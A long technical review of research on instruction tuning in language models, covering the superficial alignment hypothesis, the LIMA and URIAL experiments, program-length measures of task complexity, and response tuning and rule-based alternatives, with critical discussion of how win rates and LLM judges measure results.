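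The older models caught up quickly, as one would expect if pretraining had already given them most of what they needed. That conclusion seems reasonable for multiple-choice questions but less safe for mathematics, because 600,000 practice problems could teach a good deal of mathematics as well as a format. The results also weaken a common argument for latent ability, because a recent base model that answers questions well may not have learned to do so from ordinary web text.

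Researchers can avoid some of the instruction data in a base model's training by using a checkpoint from before midtraining. The OLMo 2 release includes thousands of intermediate checkpoints and the full training data. But most recent models are released without their pretraining data, so outsiders cannot tell how much instruction data a given base model has seen.

### Where the mixture account falls short

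Many requests do not match any familiar type of document. For example, a user may want a tax rule explained in lower case, without commas, in exactly four bullet points. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with an artificial language, models failed when a prompt used a concept that was missing from pretraining. The researchers suggested that a model could handle some new concepts by separating content from form and recombining the two, but left this for future work. The mixture formula does not explain how a network would do this. It takes as given the model's probability of a good answer under the right type of document, which is most of what needs explaining when the request is unusual.

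Post-training also teaches some things that were not in the pretraining data. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of the syntax Claude uses to call external tools, which no character in the pretraining data could have known. It is unclear how far such learning goes. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in pretraining, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

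Researchers also have no agreed list of document types and no way to read their weights from a network. Once a model has done something, a researcher can usually think of some kind of document that would explain it. InstructGPT's tendency to answer in English when the request was in another language is a useful check, because the account seems to predict the opposite. People who ask a question in French mostly get answers in French, so raising the weight of documents in which requests are met should have made French replies more likely.

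## How much information tuning adds

OpenAI remarked of InstructGPT that tuning "unlocks" abilities the model already has. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned a similar idea into a testable claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". This is close to the mixture account, with formats in place of document types.

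The hypothesis has a practical consequence. If tuning mostly teaches a style, a small set of examples should be enough.

### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and drew the last 50 from an older collection of tasks. They chose varied prompts but kept the responses similar in style. For instance, they excluded forum answers containing "I" or "my", because an assistant would not write that way. They used no preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

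Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a model tuned from the same base on 52,000 examples. These results were striking in 2023, but both figures include ties, and the workers preferred GPT-4's reply in the other 57% of cases.

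In experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, training on sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples made no difference to the model's helpfulness, which ChatGPT graded from 1 to 6. Filtering the answers for quality raised the grade by half a point, and training on varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than training on wikiHow articles, whose titles are all "how to" questions.

The dialogue experiment is perhaps the best evidence in the paper. LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and in 6 of 10 test conversations it stopped following the prompt within three turns. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues and tuned the base model again on all 1,030 examples, the set Shi and colleagues later used. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures dropped from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The test was small, with only ten conversations, but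 30 dialogues could hardly have taught a network to converse from nothing.

The main comparison is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks. It shows that tuning on a thousand examples can produce replies people like, but people judging a letter or parenting advice are largely judging style. A method that teaches style will therefore do well in the comparison, whatever happens to the model's other abilities.

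### Where base and tuned models choose different words

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked at the output probabilities directly. They had a tuned model write a reply, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the tuned model's reply up to that point, then looked up where the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. They called the position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

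Across 1,000 requests, the tuned model's token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The share of shifted positions, where the token fell outside the top three, was between about 5% and 8% for all three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models compared. Only one of the three tuned models had been trained with reinforcement learning.

The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone of a reply or organise it, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However" and "Here", and words that begin a refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The content usually came at unshifted positions. In a reply about dogs, these included the answer, "Chihuahua", and details of the breed's size. The differences were also concentrated near the start of the reply. After about the first five tokens, the tuned model's choice ranked on average within the base model's top five.

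This is good evidence that the base model had the facts. It is much weaker evidence that tuning changed little, because the base model never had to write its own reply. At every position it was continuing text that the tuned model had begun, and after "Thank you for asking! The" even a pure text predictor can predict that an answer will follow. On the mixture account, those opening words largely determine which kind of document the model continues, so we would expect the two models to agree later in the reply. Counting tokens also gives every token the same weight. On these figures, the base model's first choice would differ about 22 times in a 100-token reply, and a single different word at the start can lead to a worksheet instead of an answer.

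### A prompt in place of tuning

If a good opening is enough, a prompt might supply it. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, that contains a general description of a helpful assistant and three sample exchanges. It stays the same whatever the user asks. The sample questions are about renewable energy, how a detective could get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole some money. The replies restate the question in a friendly way, go through numbered points and end with a summary. The reply about the friend offers sympathy, practical suggestions and a warning.

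GPT-4 graded most of the replies and ChatGPT graded the safety ones, both on a scale of 1 to 5. The base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, and its official tuned version averaged 4.44. For Llama-2-70B, the scores were 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 for the tuned version. The weaker Llama-2-7B scored 4.33 with URIAL, below its tuned version's 4.47, but the base version scored only 2.90 with a bare template, so the prompt closed most of the gap. A different set of three samples worked equally well on Mistral.

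These grades have the same weakness as LIMA's. Clarity, depth and engagement were three of the six criteria, and the sample replies were written to have all three. The prompted models were still weak at mathematics and code.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) reports a wider comparison on MT-Bench, a test with a request and a follow-up. On the first request, base models with URIAL were competitive, but only Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, which Lin and colleagues had already tested, matched their official tuned versions. On the follow-up, all the prompted models did significantly worse than the tuned ones, probably because URIAL has no sample with a second turn. LIMA also lacked such samples until 30 dialogues were added.

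A less expected result of the same comparison was that base models could follow instructions to some extent without URIAL, given suitable settings for how the program picks tokens. Hewitt and colleagues later got a base model to follow instructions by adjusting its output probabilities with a few hand-written rules.

### Tuning data that contradicts the model

LIMA and URIAL are about how many examples a model needs. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked in *Learning or Self-aligning?* whether it matters if the examples contain facts that are new to the model.

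Ren and colleagues first asked each base model a set of questions, with worked examples in the prompt, to find out which answers it gave before tuning. For each model, they then built several tuning sets that differed in how far their facts agreed with those answers. They tuned copies of the model on these sets and tested them on both the same kind of question and other kinds. Tuning data normally supplies both a way of behaving and some extra knowledge, and this design let them separate the two.

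The extra knowledge rarely helped, and it sometimes did considerable harm. Tuning worked best when the model's knowledge stayed consistent before and after. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025) summarizes the finding as tuning that fits instructions to knowledge already in the model. The finding also suggests a way to prepare data. The method in *NILE* (2024) prompts the base model to write down what it knows about each instruction, uses that text to revise the response, and filters out poor revisions.

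Ren and colleagues' result fits the superficial alignment hypothesis quite well. But it concerns facts, and the hypothesis covers abilities too.

### Tasks where more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, replaced preference judgements with tests that have right answers. They tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on between 100 and 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take two steps to answer. On every task, the score *P* grew with the number of examples *D* roughly as

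$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where *b* is a constant fitted to each curve. If *b* were 5, ten times as much data would multiply the score by about 1.6. The relation has to break down somewhere, since no score can exceed 100%, but there was no plateau at a thousand examples. IFEval scores rose as well, though less regularly than scores in mathematics.

One of their comparisons shows why LIMA had looked so good. They tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school math problems from the GSM8K training set. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the math copy solved 46.5%. GPT-4o then compared the two copies' replies to the test problems, using the LIMA paper's judging prompt. It chose the LIMA copy's replies 84.4% of the time and the math copy's 0.24% of the time, evidently giving more weight to a pleasant manner than to a correct answer. On the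 two-step questions, though, it favoured the more accurate copy, so such judges are not always this misleading.

Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, which fits the hypothesis, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the number of examples grew. The researchers conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

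Their test of new knowledge is less convincing. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training data ended and wrote two questions about each. One asked for the fact itself, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other required a further step, such as who that artist's father is. After training on the events, the base model correctly answered 65% of the direct questions and 37% of the two-step ones. A copy trained first on two-step reasoning about older facts, then on the events, correctly answered 81% and 55%. They take this as a sign that the copy learned new facts better.

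But the practised copy started ahead, scoring 32% and 27% before either model had seen the events, compared with 8% and 12% for the base model. The base model gained more on direct questions (57 points against 49), and the gains on two-step questions were almost equal (25 and 28). The practised copy's advantage is clearer when the event is in the prompt, where it gained 44 points on two-step questions and the base model gained 22. So practice seems to have improved the use of a fact more than the learning of it. The direct questions were also used in training, so those scores measure memorisation, and invented details remained a major source of error. These results do little to contradict Ren and colleagues.

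Lambert has criticised the hypothesis on similar grounds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat the two objections as the same argument, which is that if the model already had the abilities before tuning, a little tuning should bring its performance to its ceiling, but on many tasks it does not.

The objection is a fair one against the slogan that a thousand examples are enough, but it is weaker against the claim that abilities come from pretraining. A model could already have the skills to solve a math problem and still need many examples before it uses them reliably. Its performance would then rise with more examples, just as it would if tuning were teaching it the skills.

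### Changing only the last step

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the matter by defining "superficial". Their definition concerns the model's last step, where a matrix $W$ turns the final vector $h_t$ into token scores. Changing only $W$ can make some words more likely than others in a given context, but it cannot change how the earlier layers process the text or combine information from different positions. Chen and colleagues therefore call superficial any part of a tuned model's behaviour that changing $W$ alone could produce.

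To find that part, they froze all the layers of a base Llama-2 model and trained a correction $\Delta W$ to make the token probabilities from $(W + \Delta W)h_t$ match those of Llama-2-chat, the tuned version, as closely as possible. Training on the chat model's own probabilities kept new data from bringing in outside knowledge.

The corrected models stopped giving toxic and unsafe replies altogether, like the chat models. They recovered on average 58% of the improvement on mathematics and 78% on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers (for TruthfulQA, true and informative ones) that Chen and colleagues measured, with the LIMA examples and the URIAL prompt for comparison.

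| Test and model size | Base model | LIMA examples | URIAL prompt | New output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7 billion | 3.7 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K, 13 billion | 6.6 | 11.4 | 17.7 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| TruthfulQA, 7 billion | 34 | 42 | 41 | 66 | 68 |
| TruthfulQA, 13 billion | 23 | 51 | 50 | 55 | 71 |

An example from Chen and colleagues shows both the gain and its limit. Asked for the total price of some pastries, the base model opened with the heading "Solution" and added up the wrong numbers. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost", worked out the three subtotals correctly and then wrote $204 + $160 + $330 = $894. The chat model got the correct total, $694. The better opening led the model to set out the problem properly, but adding three numbers depends on the frozen layers.

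The same division appears in the probabilities, which differed most between the base and chat models over roughly the first ten tokens. The new output layer removed nearly all of the difference there, but less of it later in the reply. Lin and colleagues also found the largest shifts early in the reply, but these results show that the smaller, later shifts can matter more to the answer.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to the definition because they see no reason to count knowledge as latent in a model only if a linear change at the very end can reach it. An output layer can also be large, with about 410 million weights for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers. When the researchers trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, they found that other methods reached higher scores while adding far less information.

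### Task complexity

Supporters of the hypothesis had measured the number of examples, the number of weights changed, or the length of a prompt, while critics had looked at whether scores kept rising. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put these different measures on one scale, the length of the shortest computer program that can do the task.

A task *T*, in their definition, has a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. For grade-school mathematics, the inputs are word problems and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the distribution. The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program *P* that scores at least $\delta$:

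$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\,\}.$$

This measure is related to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Here, though, the program has to handle a range of inputs and can make some mistakes. A program that solved 90% of math problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it would have to process English as well as do arithmetic.

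Now suppose the program can use a language model's weights $\theta$ without their counting towards its length. The conditional complexity is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\},$$

where $P_\theta$ is the program with access to the weights. The difference between the two complexities is the information that the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that for many useful tasks the first quantity is large and the second is small. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for "small", and instead plot the best score they can reach at each length.

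Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit. They looked for short ones in three ways.

**Data.** The program contains some training examples, tunes the model on them and then does the task. It uses the model itself to compress the examples, so a token to which the model gives probability *p* takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, and text the model already expects takes very few. The three-token response from the start of this report, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, would take 1 + 3.32 + 0.15 = 4.47 bits. This is the tuning loss in different units.

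**Adapters.** The program contains a small set of extra weights that it attaches to the model. The usual kind, LoRA, represents the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the thinnest version needs 8,192 numbers (about 131,000 bits at 16 bits each) instead of 16.8 million. A variant also learns how many bits to use for each number.

**Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt, which it puts in front of every input. This covers URIAL as well as plain worked examples.

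The length includes the Python script that runs everything (about 2,000 to 8,400 bits) but not standard software libraries. The script is a large part of the total for the shortest programs.

Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, data at intermediate lengths, and adapters at the longest. Without any adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program that short cannot contain enough information to teach arithmetic, so the model's low initial score must have been mostly a failure to use what it had already learned.

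This partly weakens the argument from Raghavendra and colleagues' rising curves. A program about the size of one photograph (151 kilobytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter model to 78.4%, and even the longest programs did not improve on that by much. Most of the performance therefore takes little information, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that reaching the ceiling may take considerably more.

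### The figures for instruction following

For instruction following, the team used IFEval, which has no training set, so they made one. They took 15,000 prompts with IFEval-style constraints from the Tülu 3 data and had the post-trained 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 write ten replies to each. They kept about 37,000 replies after removing duplicates and those that failed the checks.

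They then looked for programs for Olmo 3 7B at different stages of its training. With random weights, the best score was 26.6%, well above zero, presumably because gibberish can satisfy some instructions, such as a ban on commas. With pretrained weights, the best score was 68.5%.

Reaching 68.5% took about $2.5 \times 10^7$ bits, or 3 megabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about $10^4$ bits, a little over a kilobyte, added hardly anything to the model's score. These figures suggest that post-training mostly makes an existing ability easier to reach, reducing the information needed by a factor of more than a thousand. It also improves the score. The best result for SmolLM3, a smaller open model, rose from 49.6% to 70.5%.

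Some of these upper limits may be very loose. SmolLM3 needed $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits to reach its best GSM8K score before post-training, about enough to store all 3 billion of its weights. But those weights came from training on a dataset of about $3 \times 10^7$ bits. A program that stored the dataset and repeated the training should, in principle, get the same result with less than a thousandth as many bits. The 3 megabytes for IFEval may also shrink if somebody finds a better method, which would make the effect of post-training look smaller.

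The second problem is that both models had already practised on IFEval-style constraints and GSM8K training problems during post-training, so a program for either test had little left to add. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the drop. Anyone trying to explain why tuning generalises would be more interested in how much a kilobyte would achieve for a model whose post-training had nothing resembling IFEval, which is a separate question.

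Most of the experiments use pretrained checkpoints from before midtraining, which avoids its instruction data. If the comparison with post-trained models starts from the same checkpoints, the fall from megabytes to a kilobyte includes the effect of midtraining as well as post-training. For Olmo 3, this is 150 billion tokens of midtraining and long-context data, followed by 45 billion tokens of post-training across the model family. Developers use far more data than the shortest known program would need, but they are training for much more than one test.

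The team could not estimate how long a program would have to be to do these tasks without a model, so they could not compute how much information about a task the model contains. Half of the hypothesis, that these tasks are complex, is therefore an assumption based on common sense, though it seems a safe one.

### Why a short program can have complicated effects

Measurements showing that tuning adds little information do not support the further conclusion that it does something simple, such as turning up a single signal for "answer this".

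The length of a program measures only what somebody has to add to the model, not what the model does in response. For example, a single bit can tell a model that writes both French and German which language to use. The instruction can be this short because the network is complicated enough to supply the vocabulary and grammar of that language, and some way of keeping to it for the rest of the reply.

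A short program can also change a great deal inside the model, because programs that store data run ordinary training, which can alter every weight. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss earlier work that compressed the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per weight. For SmolLM3, that would be 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of their largest dataset. The dataset, the base weights and a training script together determine the new weights, so the same change can look small when described by the program and spread over the whole network when described by the weight differences. Neither description shows which parts of the network matter.

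The shortest program also doesn't have to work the way a real tuned model does. A prompt, an adapter and a set of examples can all bring a model to the same IFEval score. The prompt leaves every weight unchanged, while training on examples may change them all. Equal scores are not evidence that the prompted and trained models count words or keep to lower case by the same internal steps.

The token counts have a similar limitation, because two models can put nearly the same probability on each token and still respond quite differently to more training. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models towards a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, weakened it with further training, and then trained for it again. The models picked it up much faster the second time, as they also did when the behaviour was a positive or negative tone. The researchers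 attribute this to traces of the earlier training that may hardly show in the output probabilities.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues first planned to look inside the models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into a large set of simpler features. They wanted to see which features changed during tuning. But two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint produced very different features, so the researchers could not tell whether a change came from the model or the autoencoder. After some months they gave up this plan and measured the length of programs instead.

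## Instruction following from training that does not teach it

Hewitt and colleagues studied which parts of instruction tuning a model needs to follow instructions. They removed the instructions from the data, then the variety of tasks, and finally the training itself. In each case, the model still answered many requests. They call this implicit instruction tuning, meaning instruction following that comes from a method not designed to teach it.

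### Responses without instructions

The first experiment began as a check for another project. It removed the instructions entirely, as the extreme case of making them worse, and Hewitt and colleagues expected the resulting model to produce nonsense.

One experiment trained a model on the 1,030 responses in the LIMA data without their instructions. Each response went in the usual chat template with the user's turn left blank, and the loss was otherwise the same as in instruction tuning. This training, known as response tuning, makes a model more likely to write text like LIMA's responses, but gives it no direct information about which response belongs to which request.

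The team tuned copies of two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024, this way and tuned other copies on the full LIMA pairs. All the models then answered the requests in AlpacaEval, choosing the most probable token at each step. The judge compared each response-tuned model with its instruction-tuned counterpart, with a correction for reply length. Equally good models would each win 50% of the time. Averaged over five training runs, response-tuned Llama won 43.3% of the time and response-tuned OLMo won 43.7%. The untuned base models won 2.4% and 4.7%, respectively.

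Hewitt and colleagues checked two possible shortcuts. Llama still won 41.8% of comparisons when arbitrary letters replaced the template's labels, so the labels were not the explanation. Some responses also begin by restating the request, which gives the model something like an instruction followed by its answer. The researchers used GPT-4 to find 99 such responses in LIMA and rewrite them without the restatement. Response-tuned OLMo still won 43.3% of comparisons on the edited data.

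The likely explanation is that the base model already connects requests with suitable answers but rates other continuations as more probable. The team tested this with pairs of requests from Alpaca, another instruction dataset, checking whether a model given one request rated that request's response as more probable than the other's. A model that ignored the request would succeed half the time. The Llama base model succeeded 80.4% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

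A small example shows how response tuning could make use of this. Suppose a base model can continue a request in only three ways: with another request (probability 0.9989), with the right answer (0.001), or with an answer to some other question (0.0001). Now suppose training shifts the odds as the mixture account describes, making all answers 10,000 times as likely relative to everything else, whatever the request. The three options then have relative weights of 0.9989, 10 and 1, which, divided by their sum, give probabilities of about 0.08, 0.83 and 0.08. The model now usually gives the right answer, although the training did not connect that answer to the request.

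The ranking test is easy, though. A tiramisu recipe and an explanation of kickball differ in topic, so a model could often pick the right response by matching it to the instruction's topic. A harder test would compare two tiramisu recipes, only one of which stays within a requested 100-word limit.

### Response tuning on other models

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently tried response tuning on four newer base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and two sizes of Gemma 2. They trained on responses from LIMA, Alpaca (52,000 examples written by GPT-4) and Dolly (15,000 written by people). Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the response-tuned models won 35% to 46% of comparisons with their instruction-tuned counterparts, as judged by GPT-4.

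Three students also rated replies to 805 requests. They found between 81% and 97% of the response-tuned models' replies acceptable, compared with 86% to 99% for the instruction-tuned models and 1% to 6% for the base models. These ratings are better evidence than the win rates because they measure whether a reply was acceptable, not just whether it beat another one.

When the students compared replies directly, they called most comparisons a tie. When they did pick a winner, they chose the instruction-tuned model more often in all twelve cases. An and colleagues examined losing replies and found that the instruction-tuned model had often used a format better suited to the request. Pairing therefore seems to help a model choose among reasonable ways of replying.

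The response tuning result appears to conflict with FLAN, where a model tuned on bare inputs and outputs did much worse on new tasks than one tuned with instructions. One possible reason is that FLAN's bare inputs trained the model to produce an answer without being told the task. Response tuning uses no inputs, so it cannot train the model to do this. The two methods were also evaluated on very different tests, and nobody has compared them on the same one.

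An and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn when to refuse without seeing any harmful requests. They added 500 refusals to 1,000 LIMA responses and tested the tuned models on four sets of unsafe requests. The larger Gemma model's average refusal rate rose from 24% to 72%, compared with 80% after training on the paired requests and refusals. Mistral reached only 41% with response tuning, compared with 69% with the pairs. However, the refusals contained a good deal of information about the missing requests. For example, one was a refusal to help with violence towards animals.

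In another experiment, the team tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 responses taken from news articles instead of an instruction dataset. GPT-4o had first rewritten these excerpts in the friendly tone of an assistant, so the model was still learning from something close to an assistant's replies. GPT-4 then graded the tuned model's replies on a scale of 1 to 5. They averaged 3.24, compared with 3.70 after training on LIMA's responses and 2.12 for the base model.

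The effect also appears without training. When An and colleagues deleted the sample requests from a version of the URIAL prompt and kept the sample replies, base models scored about as well as with the full prompt. The shortened prompt still explained where the user's query and the assistant's answer would appear.

### Training on a single task

Response tuning shows a model a wide range of good replies, so the model may only have to learn what good replies look like. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by tuning models on one narrow task at a time, using outputs that would be bad replies to most requests. They expected a tuned model either to do its one task whatever the request or to write poor text.

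They used five datasets. In one, the input was "Write a poem called" followed by a title, and the output was the poem, often a famous one. The other four paired dish names with recipes, school math problems with solutions, short requests with Python code, and two chess players' ratings with the moves of a game. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won against the same base model tuned on LIMA, averaged over five runs.

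| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Python code | 374 | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| School math | 1,000 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Training on four of the five tasks produced a model that won far more often than its base model. These models mostly did not answer other requests with poems or recipes. When asked how US states got their names, the recipe-tuned model began with a hyphen, as its training recipes did, but then gave a fairly coherent answer.

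The models went back to their training style when a request resembled their training data. Solutions in the math dataset end with four hash marks and a number. For requests similar to school math problems, the math-tuned model used the dataset's style and notation throughout. For most others, it replied normally and then added the hash marks and a number, even if the request had nothing to do with mathematics.

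The chess-tuned models were the exception, replying to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways, which makes the first tokens very predictable. Another possible reason is that a pair of ratings followed by a list of moves does not look like a request and a reply, so the model had less to carry over to ordinary questions. One failed task is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

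Pairing instructions with responses might be enough to shift a base model towards answering, and so might training on varied responses. These experiments do not show that neither matters, because single-task training and response tuning each remove only one of them. Single-task training lacks variety, but "Write a poem called" is still an instruction, and the poem carries it out. Response tuning drops the instructions and trains on varied responses alone. The news experiment comes closest to removing both, though it keeps the assistant's tone.

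A model tuned only to write code may also answer medical questions. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend testing such a model before release as thoroughly as a general-purpose chatbot.

### Combining a base model with three rules

If such different kinds of training all produce instruction following, the change they have to make may be simple. A base model would also produce most of the tokens a tuned model produces, but that does not make the remaining tokens easy to get right. A weak chess program may play the same move as a strong one in 95% of positions, and finding the strong program's moves in the other 5% could still be very hard.

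To show that a simple change can be enough, Hewitt and colleagues wrote a tiny language model by hand and combined it with Llama-2-7B in a product of experts. This method multiplies the two models' probabilities for each token and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. For a token *w* after the text *x*,

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

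where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary. A token needs a reasonable probability from both models to do well, so the rules can hold back a word that the base model likes, but they cannot easily force in one that it considers absurd.

The handwritten model gives each token a score $r(w, x)$ and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. Multiplying the base model's probabilities by these has the same effect as adding the scores to the base model's logits, which are its token scores before softmax.

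Suppose the base model gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.02, and the rules add 3 to its logit and leave the other logits unchanged. The token's odds start at 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. Adding 3 to the logit multiplies the odds by $e^3$, about 20.1, to give about 0.41. The new probability is 0.41/1.41, or about 0.29.

The first rule makes the model more likely to stop as the reply gets longer. It adds 15 × *n*/250 to the end token's logit after *n* tokens of the reply, so the bonus is 3 at token 50 and 6 at token 100. Without this rule, the base model tends to keep going. The rule depends only on length, because the base model's probabilities already reflect where a reply could sensibly end. In the middle of a sentence, for example, the end token might have a probability of one in a million, and a bonus of 3 would raise that to only about twenty in a million.

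The second rule changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. It lowers the scores of the angle bracket and vertical bar that make up the template's markers, which a base model tends to repeat. It also lowers the scores of "I", "We", "What" and "should", because base models often use such words in responses that don't answer the question, such as "I don't know". It slightly raises the scores of the remaining seven tokens, which include the line break, the exclamation mark and symbols for lists and headings.

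The third rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token already in the reply. During development, the team noticed that the base model often wrote a reasonable first sentence and then kept producing variations on it.

With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its LIMA-tuned version, up from 2.4% without them. The best single-task training on the same model did about as well. The next table shows what happened when the team removed one rule at a time.

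| Rule removed | Win rate of the other two |
|---|---|
| More likely to stop over time | 10.4% |
| Penalty for repeated tokens | 14.3% |
| Fixed changes to 15 tokens | 16.3% |

The rule about stopping mattered most. The three drops total about 32 percentage points, more than the 22 points that the rules gained together, so the rules evidently work better in combination.

The rules do not represent the meaning of a request, but they depend partly on its wording. In the published code, the repetition penalty also covers the tokens of the instruction, although the paper mentions only the response. This directly discourages the model from repeating the request or writing a similar one, which is the typical failure of a base model. The finished rules are simple, but the team chose them after watching the model fail, and adjusted the rules and their weights by hand on a separate set of 56 requests.

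Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) explain when an even simpler change can work in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*. They add one fixed list of numbers to a model's logits at every step, which is like the second rule but covers the whole vocabulary. This matches the ideal correction exactly if each token needs the same adjustment in every context, apart from a constant added to all tokens at once. Their experiments mostly used models that were already instruction-tuned, and the method improved scores on mathematics and reasoning.

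A fixed adjustment could suppress commas in every reply, but it could not suppress them only when a user asks. Hewitt and colleagues' rules have almost the same limit, so when the combined model follows a particular request, the base model has to supply the connection between the request and the reply.

### What the win rates measure

The win rate of 24.4% means that a judge preferred the combined model's replies about a quarter of the time to those of a small model tuned on a thousand examples. It does not measure how often the model followed its instructions. Hewitt and colleagues printed three of its replies without picking the best ones, and they consider only one, an explanation of kickball, a really good answer. The reply about the names of US states began with general facts about the country instead.

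They treat win rates above about 10% as typical of models that give reasonable replies. The rules without the stopping bonus only just exceed that threshold, as does OLMo tuned on Python code. The base models may also score very low partly because they keep writing after an acceptable answer. If so, some of the improvement comes from learning when to stop, which is useful but a much narrower ability than understanding requests in general.

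The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on Alpaca's responses, the students in An and colleagues' study preferred the response-tuned model in 4% of comparisons and the instruction-tuned one in 16%, and called the other 80% a tie. The response-tuned model's win rate is 44% if each tie counts as half a win, and 20% if ties are ignored. It was 39% with GPT-4 as the judge, which had to pick a winner. A win rate near 40% can therefore mean that people saw no difference most of the time and usually preferred the other model when they did.

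Improving the style of the responses also raised the win rate with this judge more than adding the instructions did. An and colleagues had a language model rewrite the Dolly responses to be clearer, better organised and friendlier. On Llama-3.1-8B, response tuning on the rewritten data won 66% of comparisons with response tuning on the originals, while instruction tuning on the original pairs won 59% against the same opponent.

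Neither team tested the models on constraints that a program could check, as IFEval does. An and colleagues did use six benchmarks with right answers, and the average scores of response-tuned and instruction-tuned models differed by at most 2.2 points. This shows that response tuning harmed the models' knowledge and reasoning about as little as instruction tuning did, but not whether a response-tuned model would write exactly four bullet points when asked. Pairing instructions with responses seems likely to matter for such requests, since instruction-tuned models were already better at choosing a suitable format.

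### Instruction data in the base models

If a base model has already trained on instruction data, it is less surprising that a small change brings back the behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues therefore included OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose developers say they did not intentionally put instruction data in its pretraining. Response tuning and training on most of the single tasks also worked on this model, and An and colleagues got a win rate of 37% from a response-tuned OLMo-7B. These effects therefore do not require deliberately added instruction data, although ordinary web pages contain many questions with answers. Hewitt and colleagues reported the rule-based model only for Llama-2-7B, which has no such assurance about its pretraining data, so that result lacks this check.

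An and colleagues argue that their main base models could not have seen much data in the chat template's format, because the models answered so badly before tuning. That seems reasonable for this format, but the models may still have seen instruction data in another one.

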